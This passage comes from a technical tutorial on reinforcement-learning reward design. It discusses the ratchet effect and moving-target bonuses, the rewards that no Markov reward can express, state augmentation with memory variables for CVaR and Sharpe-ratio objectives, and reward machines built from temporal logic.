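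$$b - b\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k\lambda(1-\lambda)^{k-1} = b\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\lambda}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this comes to 18% of $b$, so a firm that thinks it pays 1 for each extra unit actually pays 0.18.

| Speed of target, $\lambda$ | Share of $b$ left, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Share of $b$ left, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed target) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 9% |
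| 0.5 | 18% | 2% |
| 1 (target is the last result) | 10% | 1% |

The bottom row shows the profit-change bonus again, with its share of $1-\gamma$. The loss is larger for patient agents, who give more weight to the higher targets that follow a good result.

People hold back performance now because good results raise the standard for later bonuses, which economists call the ratchet effect. If effort doesn't reduce the worker's payoff, the linear version does no damage, since an extra unit always brings the worker some net gain. But suppose the effort of producing $e$ units reduces the worker's payoff by $e^2/2$. With $b = 1$, the worker would produce 1 unit under a fixed target and only 0.18 under the moving one. The firm's fixed bonus does more damage because it gives the worker a reason to have a bad quarter even when a good one takes no more effort.

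Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, studied this problem for enterprises in planned economies, where he described targets based partly on current performance as almost universal. In his model, an enterprise weighs today's reward against tomorrow's more ambitious targets over many periods, with random influences on results and an explicit feedback rule for setting targets. Randomness would not change the formula above. The bonus and the target rule are both linear, so random disturbances add to the total without changing what an extra unit is worth.

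*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, explains why planners adjusted targets. A firm usually knows more than the planner about what it can produce, and the planner learns from the firm's performance. A designer who fixes the target permanently avoids the ratchet effect but cannot correct a badly set target.

Alternation can also arise without any reward for improvement. In *Performance Cycles*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2023) analysed a decision maker whose pay depends on the sum of the last two outputs, with each extra unit of the sum adding less to pay than the one before. Extra output therefore adds less to pay after a high output than after a low one, so the best choice is to ease off after a high output and work harder after a low one. They proved that the best effort swings above and below a fixed level and that the swings die away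 over time. In the firm, the swings never die away, because the bonus for a rise is the same every time. When Lagziel and Lehrer made pay depend on a discounted sum of all past outputs, the swings disappeared and effort approached its long-run level from one side.

### How people respond to moving targets

The formula assumes that people understand the rule and look ahead. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) tested this with people who stuffed and sealed envelopes for a university's alumni association. Everyone worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first. In the baseline condition, the rate stayed at 20 cents. In the individual condition, a worker who completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period earned only 10 cents per envelope in the second. The experimenters told the workers this rule in advance. They had chosen 29 because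 about three quarters of the baseline workers could beat it.

Holding back was profitable, and most people did it. At the baseline averages of 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second, a worker who stopped at 29 would earn about \$14.70 in total, compared with \$11.40 for working at full speed throughout.

| Condition | Workers | Average output, first period | Share completing 29 or fewer |
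|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, fixed rate | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| Individual threshold | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| Group threshold | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| Group threshold, with discussion | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

In the group conditions, the rate fell for all seven workers if four or more of them exceeded 29. Each worker could hope that the others would hold back, and output stayed close to the baseline. A three-minute conversation beforehand brought back much of the restriction, although nobody could enforce an agreement. The experiment is strong evidence that people respond to a rule they know, but weaker evidence about ordinary workplaces, where workers have to guess how management will react and may take months to learn.

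In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), workers chose between high and low output, and firms then chose how much to charge them in the next period. Many able workers chose low output at first to avoid a higher charge later. When the experimenters introduced competition, this effect nearly vanished, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. A reinforcement learning agent has no other employer to go to, so its position is closer to the case without competition.

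The best field evidence comes from a Chilean drinks company, where a reorganisation in August 2016 replaced supervisors' judgement with a public formula for sales goals. Some supervisors had raised goals sharply after good months and others had hardly done so, but the company's formula treated everyone alike. In *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) compared salespeople who had worked under different supervisors, before and after the change. They estimated that reducing this ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales about twice as much as going from an average to a high level. The ratcheting formula shows the same pattern, with nearly half the incentive gone by $\lambda = 0.1$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

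The company's new formula also had a ratchet. It set each month's goal as the sum of 25% of last month's sales, 15% and 10% of sales in the two months before that, and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. These weights add up to 1, so each extra sale eventually raises later goals by a total of one sale. If the bonus were linear in sales minus goal, a salesperson who discounted the future by 1% a month would keep only about 6.5% of the apparent incentive. This is a rough guide, because the real bonus depended on the ratio of sales to goal and had a cap. Daily sales did slow as people neared and passed their monthly goals, by 8.3% at 80 to 90% of the goal and by 27% above 120%. The cap, which applied at 125%, may explain part of the drop at the top.

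In *The Ratchet Effect* (2024), Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer analyzed nine annual surveys of senior managers from 2011 to 2019 and rejected the ratchet effect for this group. Targets rose after good performance, as the ratchet effect predicts, but managers who had done well also found their next targets easier to reach. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. One explanation is that companies raised targets by less than managers' prospects had improved, leaving the managers some benefit from their success. The finding rests on the managers' own view of difficulty, but it shows that rising targets, the usual evidence for the ratchet effect, do not prove that performing well left managers worse off. The designer of a written reward rule can calculate the value of an extra unit directly, without relying on anyone's perceptions.

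### Tasks that need a history-dependent reward

The owner who wants profit can use profit as the reward, but some other goals can't be expressed as a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent on a grid that observes only its position. Its designer wants it to always move in the same direction, but doesn't mind which. No reward based on position, action and next position can make the four policies that do this better than all others.

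Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and it is easier to follow with a shop. The shop alternates between summer and winter whatever it does, and each season it either holds a sale or does not. The owner wants exactly one sale a year and does not care when. A Markov reward gives one number for the summer choice and another for the winter choice, so the value of a policy is a sum of two separate parts. Writing the summer choice first, with S for a sale and N for none, we get

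$$V(\mathrm{S,N}) + V(\mathrm{N,S}) = V(\mathrm{S,S}) + V(\mathrm{N,N})$$

The two policies on the left cannot both beat the two on the right. A simple history-dependent reward solves the problem by giving 1 whenever this season's choice differs from last season's. Like the firm's bonus, this rewards alternation, but here the owner wants alternation.

Abel and colleagues proved that such failures exist whether a task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions an agent produces). The theorem assumes a finite environment with a fixed definition of state, deterministic policies and deterministic Markov rewards. It also assumes a given discount factor, though the researchers found some tasks that no Markov reward can express under any discount factor. Whether a reward succeeds depends on the values or returns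 it produces from the starting state, not on how quickly an agent would learn. As with the profit bonus, a larger state would remove the difficulty, because the reward for alternating would be Markov if the state included last season's choice.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains what goes wrong in terms of preferences. If someone's preferences over histories satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, each history can be assigned a utility $u$. Rewards equal to the change in $u$ at each step then add up to the right total, by the same cancellation as before, but each reward may depend on the whole history. For a Markov reward, the preferences must also meet a further condition, which is that putting the same first step before two possible futures may weaken or remove the preference between them but must never reverse it. The shop owner's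 preferences violate this condition, because a winter sale is welcome after a summer without one but unwelcome after a summer sale.

Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Its designer wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty for variance. If the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. The agent has to remember the first number to follow this plan. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies other risk-sensitive tasks and tasks with several objectives.

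For small problems, a designer can check whether a history-dependent reward is necessary. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either returns a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies optimal or reports that none exists. It uses linear programming and runs in polynomial time, but it needs the environment's transition probabilities. They ran it on random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no such reward. Such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

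## Adding the missing memory to the state

If the reward must depend on history, the simplest remedy is to add the missing part of the past to the state, and as little else as possible. Memory variables hold this information, and the program computes them step by step from the history. Researchers call adding them to the state "state augmentation".

### The procedure

The procedure has five steps. For the firm's profit bonus, they go as follows.

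1. Write the reward rule as a formula. If $y_t$ is the profit in quarter $t$, the firm's reward is $y_t$, plus 5 if $y_t > y_{t-1}$.
2. List everything in the formula that the current state, action and next state do not determine. The action determines $y_t$, so only $y_{t-1}$ is missing.
3. Define a memory variable $m$ to hold the missing information, with a starting value and an update rule $m' = f(m,s,a,s')$. For the firm, $m$ is last quarter's profit. It starts at 3 and becomes 3 after H and 1 after L.
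4. Let the agent observe the pair $(s,m)$ in place of $s$.
5. Check that $s$, $m$, $a$ and $s'$ are enough to calculate both the reward and the next value of $m$.

In step 5, it is easy to check the reward and forget to check the update. Suppose the firm paid its bonus for beating the average profit of the last two quarters. Then $m$ has to hold both quarters' profits. Their average is enough to compute the reward, but not to compute the next average. For example, the average is 2 after profits of 1 and then 3, and also after profits of 3 and then 1. If the next profit is 3, the new average is 3 in the first case and 2 in the second.

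Searching logged data for reward conflicts is another way to check $m$. If conflicts remain once $m$ is part of the state, either the reward is random or $m$ leaves out something the reward depends on.

Once step 5 succeeds, the pair $(s,m)$ is a Markov state, and the proof is short. Write $\rho(s,m,a,s')$ for the expected reward. The starting value and the update rule fix $m_t$ once we know the history $h_t$. For every history and action, therefore,

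$$\Pr(s_{t+1}=s',\ m_{t+1}=m' \mid h_t,a_t) = P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\;\mathbf{1}\left[\,m' = f(m_t,s_t,a_t,s')\,\right]$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t \mid h_t,a_t,s_{t+1}=s'\,\right] = \rho(s_t,m_t,a_t,s')$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The right-hand sides depend on the history only through $s_t$ and $m_t$, as the definition of an MDP requires.

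Some memory variables are sums of random rewards, so their update also needs the reward $r_t$ as an input. The same argument works if the joint probability of the reward and next state depends only on $s$, $m$ and $a$.

A finite MDP with discounting always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. The best policy based on $(s,m)$ is therefore as good as the best policy based on the full history.

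### The firm, solved

The firm's state never changes, so its value depends only on $m$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bellman equations for the best policy are

$$V(1) = \max\{8 + 0.9\,V(3),\ 1 + 0.9\,V(1)\}, \qquad V(3) = \max\{3 + 0.9\,V(3),\ 1 + 0.9\,V(1)\}$$

In each pair, the first term is the value of playing H and the second is the value of playing L. Suppose the agent alternates, playing H after a low quarter and L after a high one. Then $V(1) = 8 + 0.9\,V(3)$ and $V(3) = 1 + 0.9\,V(1)$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $V(1) = 8.9 + 0.81\,V(1)$, so $V(1) = 8.9/0.19 \approx 46.84$ and $V(3) \approx 43.16$.

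To see whether alternating is best, let the agent depart from it for one quarter and then return to it.

| Last quarter's profit | Value of H now | Value of L now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 + 0.9 × 43.16 = **46.84** | 1 + 0.9 × 46.84 = 43.16 |
| 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 43.16 = 41.84 | 1 + 0.9 × 46.84 = **43.16** |

Compared with alternating, a second low quarter in a row lowers the return by 3.68, and a second high quarter in a row lowers it by 1.32. If no single departure from a policy raises the return, no series of departures does either, so alternating is the best policy. The agent starts as if last quarter's profit had been 3, so alternating gives a return of 43.16, while always playing H gives 30.

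Q-learning now needs a table with four entries instead of two. It converges to the four values above whether the agent explores by tossing a coin every quarter or by acting randomly in only 10% of quarters. Without memory, those two ways of exploring gave $Q(H)$ values of 55 and 32.5. The agent with memory earns less profit than the one without it, so the designer should be sure that the bonus rewards the right behavior before adding memory.

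### A catalogue of memory variables

A few memory variables are enough for most rewards that depend on a past value. In the table, $y$ is the current result, $r$ is the current reward and $c$ is the current cost.

| What the reward depends on | Memory variable | Update |
|---|---|---|
| The last result | Last profit | $m' = y$ |
| The best result so far | Running maximum, or high-water mark | $m' = \max(m, y)$ |
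| A target that follows results | Moving average | $m' = m + \lambda(y - m)$ |
| The total so far | Accumulated reward | $m' = m + r$ |
| How much the agent may still spend | Remaining budget | $m' = m - c$ |
| A deadline or a starting date | Time | $m' = m + 1$ |

Small changes to these formulas cover other cases. In the Charger task of Early and colleagues, $m$ is the charge, which takes only 51 values and updates in the charging zone as $m' = \min(1, m + 0.02)$. Rewards that depend on which events have happened, and in what order, need a different kind of memory, which finite-state machines provide.

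The state may need more than one added variable. Suppose the firm will close after a known number of quarters. In the last quarter, the agent should play H even after a high quarter, because no later bonus can make up for the loss from playing L. The state must then include both last quarter's profit and the number of quarters left.

How much the agent has to learn depends on which variable is added to the state. Suppose profit can take ten values. The last four profits then have 10,000 possible combinations, so a table that tracks them needs 10,000 entries for each original state and action. If the bonus is for beating the best profit so far, the running maximum is enough, and it has only ten possible values.

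If the bonus is for beating the best of the last four quarters, the running maximum fails step 5. An old record eventually drops out of the four-quarter window, and the maximum alone does not show when. Storing all four profits would work but is unnecessary. The program can instead keep the best profit of the last quarter, of the last two, of the last three and of the last four, and update each from the one before. These four numbers never decrease as the window widens, so only 715 combinations are possible.

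Moving averages are harder to store in a table. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and only two profit levels, the average can take 1,024 different values after ten quarters, because every sequence of profits gives a different average. The designer has to round the average to a grid or use a neural network that accepts any number as input.

### When only the worst outcomes count

Memory variables also help with goals that are not sums of rewards, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If a return is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 5, because the worst fifth of outcomes is half zeros and half tens. An agent with this goal may have to act differently in the same state depending on what it has earned so far. For example, it can take a gamble if it has already earned enough to absorb the loss.

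CVaR has a useful second formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_\eta \left\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ \eta - R)\right] \right\}$$

Here $R$ is the return and $\eta$ is a target. In the example, the best target is 10, the expected shortfall below it is 1, and the formula gives $10 - 1/0.2 = 5$. For a fixed target, the agent only has to keep its expected shortfall small.

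Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that one extra number is enough memory for this task. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain the method and its weaknesses in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. The memory variable $z$ starts at $-\eta$ and becomes $z' = (z + r)/\gamma$ after each reward $r$. When $z$ is negative, its absolute value is the amount by which the agent still falls short of the target. Dividing by $\gamma$ puts this amount on the scale of current rewards, since later rewards count for less in the return. With $z$ in the state, dynamic programming finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for every starting value of $z$. A search over the starting values then finds the best target.

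The weakness of Bäuerle and Ott's version is that the agent's only reward signal is a penalty for its shortfall at the end of the task, so in a task without an end it never receives any signal. The Bellman equation then contains no rewards, so a table of zeros satisfies it, and Muni and colleagues proved that this is the only bounded solution. A program that starts with a table of zeros, as Q-learning programs often do, would therefore never learn. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence proof avoids the problem by admitting only a narrow class of unbounded value functions, but it is unclear how to keep a neural network within that class.

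Muni and colleagues instead pay the agent at each step for the change in its shortfall:

$$\tilde r = \min(0,\ z + r) - \min(0,\ z)$$

They illustrate the difference with a short run in which $\gamma = 0.5$ and $z$ starts at 0.

| Step | Original reward | $z$ before | $z$ after | Signal in the 2011 method | New signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
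| 2 | +1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The discounted sum of the new signals is $-0.5 + 0.25 = -0.25$. The discounted return is $1 - 1.5 + 0.25 = -0.25$, which is 0.25 below a target of 0, so the sum equals the negative of the shortfall. This is always true, up to a constant that depends only on the starting value of $z$, because the terms cancel from one step to the next, as in reward shaping.

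The new version has a single bounded solution, which the usual algorithms can find from any bounded starting table. Muni and colleagues tested it on a grid where a robot loses 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater. With 5,000 possible values of $z$ and a small $\alpha$, the robot chose a longer route with less risk of craters. Rounding $z$ to a grid with spacing $\Delta$ lowers CVaR by at most $\gamma\Delta/((1-\gamma)\alpha)$ if rewards are never positive and the program always rounds down. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, that limit is $900\Delta$, so a very cautious agent may need a fine grid. The tests used only tables, so the method's performance with neural networks is still unknown.

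The update $z' = (z+r)/\gamma$ passes step 5 because $\gamma$ is constant. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) also studies agents that discount a reward at time $t$ by a factor such as $1/(1+t)$, which matches some patterns of human impatience better than a constant $\gamma$ does. With this factor, one more step of delay halves a reward's weight at $t = 0$ but removes only an eleventh of it at $t = 9$. The update therefore divides by a different number at each step, so the state must also include the time.

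The same cancellation works for any function $f$ of a total cost. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the accumulated cost $x$ as the memory variable and replace each step's cost $c$ with $f(x + c) - f(x)$. The new costs add up to $f(\text{total}) - f(0)$ over a whole run. They proved that the best policy needs only $x$ from the history. Their bound on the number of samples the agent needs depends on the number of original states and actions, but not on how many values $x$ can take, because the agent already knows how $x$ changes and has to learn only the environment's transitions.

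Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, apply the idea to an agent that must keep its long-run average cost within a limit. Their variable $z$ rises when a step exceeds the limit and falls when a step stays below it. The agent receives $r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z')$, where $\Phi$ is zero for negative $z$ and rises for positive $z$. Without discounting, the $\Phi$ terms cancel over a run, except for a final penalty of $\Phi(z)$ for any remaining excess cost. $\Phi$ gets steeper at first and then rises in a straight line, because if it kept getting steeper, the rewards for single steps would grow without limit as $z$ grew. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues instead gives a reward of minus infinity once the budget has run out, because it aims to keep every run within the limit.

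### Any function of the rewards

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version. Suppose the designer wants to maximise the expected value of some function $f$ of all the rewards in an episode, such as their maximum. The program pays the agent the change in $f$ at each step:

$$r_t = F_t - F_{t-1}$$

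Here $\tilde r_t$ is the original reward at step $t$, and $F_t$ is the value of $f$ for the original rewards up to and including that step. The state gains a memory variable $h$ that holds what is needed to calculate the change in $F_t$ at each step. For the maximum, $h$ is the highest reward so far, and after the first step the agent receives $\max(0, \tilde r_t - h)$. Original rewards of 2, 5, 3 and 7 become 2, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum, 7. The result is an ordinary MDP, so any standard algorithm can solve it.

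A two-step example from the paper shows why the memory is necessary. The goal is to maximise the expected value of the smaller of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a 1, it should gamble, because the smaller reward is then 0.7 on average instead of 0. After a −1, it should take the 0, because the gamble could only lower the smaller reward. This policy averages −0.15. The best policy without memory always gambles and averages −0.2. An earlier method without memory always takes the 0 and averages −0.5.

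For the minimum, mean, product and several other functions, $h$ needs only one or two numbers. In the worst case, $h$ is the full list of past rewards, which grows with every step. The median is difficult because no fixed set of running totals is enough to calculate it exactly.

Nägele and colleagues tested the method on several tasks. In a simulated moon landing, they penalised the highest speed during the flight. The agent found better compromises between low top speed and good landings than an agent penalised at every step for the square of its speed. When the task was to simplify diagrams of quantum processes, they rewarded the best diagram found at any point in the episode. An agent that maximised the ordinary sum needed about twice as many training steps to reach the same performance. But in episodes of many hundreds of steps, learning was slow at first. The researchers suggest this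 may be because an untrained agent mostly makes things worse, so it rarely sets a new record and receives zero reward at almost every step.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the Bellman equation instead of the state. The new equation combines the current reward with a summary of future rewards. When the objective is the maximum reward, the value of a state is the larger of the current reward and the discounted value of the next state. The agent doesn't have to learn a larger table, but its policy still cannot take account of the rewards already earned. In the two-step example, the agent could not do better than −0.2. The paper covers random environments only briefly and leaves a full study for later work.

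### The Sharpe ratio in trading

The Sharpe ratio is the mean of a portfolio's returns divided by their standard deviation. Investors use it to compare strategies that carry different amounts of risk. It describes a whole period, so many trading programs use a step-by-step substitute, the differential Sharpe ratio, which Moody and colleagues introduced in 1998. The program keeps moving averages of the daily return $R_t$ and of its square:

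$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})$$

The constant $\eta$, which is unrelated to the target in the CVaR formula, sets how fast the averages move. The reward is the rate at which the Sharpe ratio changes as the new return enters the averages:

$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}(R_t - A_{t-1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_{t-1}(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})}{(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}$$

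This reward depends on history through the averages $A_{t-1}$ and $B_{t-1}$. Suppose the average daily return has been 0.1%. A return of 1% then earns a reward of 0.91 if the standard deviation has been 1%, but only 0.47 if it has been 2%. According to step 5, both $A_{t-1}$ and $B_{t-1}$ therefore belong in the state.

Recent trading papers do not always include $A$ and $B$ in the state. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026, first presented at a workshop in 2023), Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues train an agent on this reward with $\eta$ of about 1/252, a time scale of one trading year. Their state contains the current portfolio weights, about 60 days of returns for each asset and three measures of market volatility. It omits $A$ and $B$, and the agent could not work them out from the rest of the state. The last 60 days make up only about 21% of the weight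 in each average, and the portfolio's returns on those days also depended on earlier portfolio weights, which the state omits.

Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, combine the differential Sharpe ratio with a penalty when the portfolio falls further below its highest value so far. Their reward therefore depends on a running maximum and the ratio's two averages. The observations they list include cash, holdings, one-day returns and technical indicators, but none of these three variables. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) also uses the differential Sharpe ratio, and a variant based on a moving average of squared drawdowns, so anyone who reuses its rewards should check that the observations include the variables those rewards depend on.

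It is unclear how much the omission hurts the agent's performance. The averages move slowly, so an agent may do reasonably well by treating them as constant. Researchers could measure the effect by training the same agent with and without the averages in its state.

Nägele and colleagues' mapping lets an agent maximise the exact Sharpe ratio instead. Its memory holds the mean return, the mean squared return and the number of steps so far. They compared this approach with the differential version in Sood and colleagues' trading environment, which covers 11 sectors of the American stock market from 2006 to 2021.

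| Period | Differential Sharpe ratio as reward | Exact Sharpe ratio as objective |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 13.33 ± 1.14 |
| Evaluation years | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 1.35 ± 0.15 |
| Test years | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |

The agent with the exact objective clearly did better in the years the agents trained on, but its advantage disappeared in later years. Both agents had fitted their training years so closely that most of what they learned was useless afterwards. The description suggests that the differential agent used the original state, which lacked the running averages. If so, the gain in training could come from the other agent's extra memory as well as from the exact objective.

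Tang and colleagues ran a similar comparison and reported test Sharpe ratios of 0.29 for the differential version, 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' mapping and 1.12 for their own method. The standard deviations across five runs were 1.22, 0.79 and 0.92, so the ranking could easily change with more runs.

### What can go wrong

A correct memory variable can still be a bad input for a neural network. The CVaR variable $z$ grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each step even when rewards are zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a shortfall of 1 becomes more than 37,000 after 100 steps without reward. Muni and colleagues proved that $z$ can safely be clipped at $\pm r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, because beyond that point no future rewards could move the agent to the other side of its target. When the memory variable is time, dividing it by the length of the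 episode also keeps it bounded.

Many programs also rescale every input by its running mean and variance. The designer then has to save those statistics with the policy, as Abbade and Costa's software allows. Otherwise the trained network could receive a different number for the same record profit.

Errors also arise when an episode ends. Suppose the firm's reward code resets last quarter's profit to 3 at the start of each episode, but the code that shows $m$ to the agent does not. If an episode ends with L, the agent starts the next one observing $m = 1$, plays H and receives 3 instead of 8. The reward again depends on history, although the state appears to include the right variable.

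The starting value can cause trouble even when both parts of the code use the same one. Sood and colleagues start $A$ and $B$ at zero, which makes the denominator of the differential Sharpe ratio zero on the first day. If the program skips that day's reward and the portfolio gains 1% on each of the first two days, the reward on the second day is about 8. After a calm year, the same gain earns a reward of 0.91. A program that resets the averages every episode therefore gives far too much weight to the first few days. Abbade and Costa set a minimum value for the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but the early rewards may still be on a different scale from later ones.

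Some combinations of state and memory may be so rare that the agent hardly learns about them. A running maximum never falls during an episode, so the agent sees its low values only near the start. Muni and colleagues start each episode with a random value of $z$. They also use each observed transition to update the table for every possible value of $z$, since they can calculate what the new signal and the next $z$ would have been. In the firm, one quarter of H would update two entries, with a reward of 8 for $m = 1$ and 3 for $m = 3$. This is possible because the designer knows the reward rule and $m$ doesn't affect the environment.

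Many policy-gradient programs train a second network, the critic, to estimate values. If the policy observes $m$ but the critic does not, the agent may still learn the wrong policy. In the firm, a critic without $m$ gives every quarter the same value, so with one-step bootstrapping the program compares only immediate rewards. After a high quarter it compares 3 for H with 1 for L, so it trains the policy to play H every time. If the program blends in full returns, the policy learns to alternate only when the blending parameter $\lambda$ is above about 0.44. A critic that observes $m$ removes the problem for every $\lambda$.

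### Rewards after deployment

An agent with a fixed policy normally has no use for rewards once training is over. But if its memory variable adds up past rewards, it needs rewards for as long as it acts. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that earlier work had overlooked this need. They write about agents with several goals, which receive a separate reward for each.

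In their example, the agent has two goals and tries to maximize the smaller of its two reward totals. Its first step gives a reward of 4 towards one of the goals, chosen at random. It then decides which goal should receive another 4. An agent that remembers the first reward always chooses the other goal and ends with totals of 4 and 4. An agent that doesn't remember chooses the wrong goal half the time, ending with 8 and 0, so its smaller total averages 2.

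Now suppose the agent also has a safe option at the start that leads to totals of 3 and 3. With true rewards it should ignore this option, since it can always get 4. But suppose the true rewards are unavailable after deployment and the designer replaces them with the predictions of a learned reward model. The model predicts the average first reward, 2 towards each goal, regardless of which goal received the 4. The agent still takes the risky first step it learned in training, but it can no longer tell which goal is behind.

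| Rewards in training | Rewards after deployment | Average smaller total |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 4 |
| True | Predicted | 2 |
| Predicted | Predicted | 3 |

An agent trained on the predicted rewards learns that it will not be able to correct the imbalance, so it takes the safe option. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise that designers who expect to lose access to the true rewards should first train the reward model and then train the agent on its predictions.

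The problem does not arise in a video game or in online trading, where the program can calculate the rewards at any time. It is more serious for robots, whose designers may measure rewards in the laboratory with motion-capture systems or thermal cameras that the finished robot will not have. Even if the robot keeps these sensors, one may fail, and then the robot can't follow its policy, even though it still observes everything else.

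The firm's agent avoids the difficulty because its memory variable depends only on its last action. When a designer can choose among several memory variables, one that depends only on states and actions is therefore safer than one that depends on rewards.

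## Using finite-state machines for rewards that depend on the order of events

In Gaon and Brafman's example, a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has ordered it and not yet received it. A finite-state machine can keep track of whether an order is open. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and events move it between states according to fixed rules.

### A machine for coffee orders

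The machine for this reward has two states, "no order" and "order open", and starts in "no order". At each step, the program checks for two events, a request and a delivery.

| Machine state | Neither | Request only | Delivery only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "order open", reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "order open", reward 0 |
| Order open | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "no order", reward 1 | Stay, reward 1 |

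If both events happen at once, the coffee fills any existing order and the request opens a new one. Here is how the machine processes a short sequence of events.

| Step | Event | State before | Reward | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivery | No order | 0 | No order |
| 2 | Request | No order | 0 | Order open |
| 3 | None | Order open | 0 | Order open |
| 4 | Request | Order open | 0 | Order open |
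| 5 | Delivery | Order open | 1 | No order |
| 6 | Delivery | No order | 0 | No order |

The robot delivers coffee three times but earns a reward only once. The request at step 4 changes nothing because an order is already open. If the designer wants the robot to deliver two coffees for two requests, the machine needs more states.

A finite-state machine can also represent the firm's profit bonus. The machine has two states, "last profit low" and "last profit high", and starts in "last profit high". The event L leads to "last profit low" and gives a reward of 1 from either state. The event H leads to "last profit high" and gives a reward of 8 from the low state or 3 from the high state.

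### Reward machines and labelling functions

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine by the following parts:

- a finite set $U$ of machine states, with a starting state $u_0$ and possibly some terminal states that end the task;
- a set of events, such as "request" and "delivery";
- a transition function $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$, which gives the next machine state when the set of events $\sigma$ occurs in state $u$;
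- a reward function $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$, which gives the reward for that step.

A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ connects the machine to the environment. It takes one step of the environment and returns the set of events that happened in it. For the robot, it might return "delivery" whenever the robot puts down a cup in the right office. For the firm, it has to look at the action, because the observed state never changes. After each step, the program computes

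$$u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')), \qquad r = \delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$$

In the general version of a reward machine, each machine state has its own Markov reward function of $s$, $a$ and $s'$. A designer can then make the reward depend on the action as well as on the events, for example by adding a penalty for effort.

The machine state is a memory variable, and $\delta_u$ provides its update rule. The pair $(s,u)$ is therefore a Markov state, by the same argument as for any other memory variable. Its transition probabilities are

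$$P(s',u' \mid s,u,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\;\mathbf{1}\left[\,u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))\,\right]$$

Researchers call this larger process the product of the environment and the machine. If the robot has 100 possible locations and the coffee machine has two states, the product has 200 states, and any standard algorithm can learn a policy on it.

### From temporal logic to machines

It is easy to make mistakes when writing a large machine by hand. The alternative is to write the reward as a temporal logic formula and have a program build the machine from it.

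Bacchus and colleagues used a logic that looks back at the past. The formula "previously $f$" is true if $f$ was true one step ago. The formula "$f$ since $g$" is true if $g$ was true at some step up to now and $f$ has been true at every step after that one. With $c$ for a request and $d$ for a delivery, the robot earns its reward whenever this formula is true:

$$d \ \wedge\ \text{previously}\,(\neg d\ \text{since}\ c)$$

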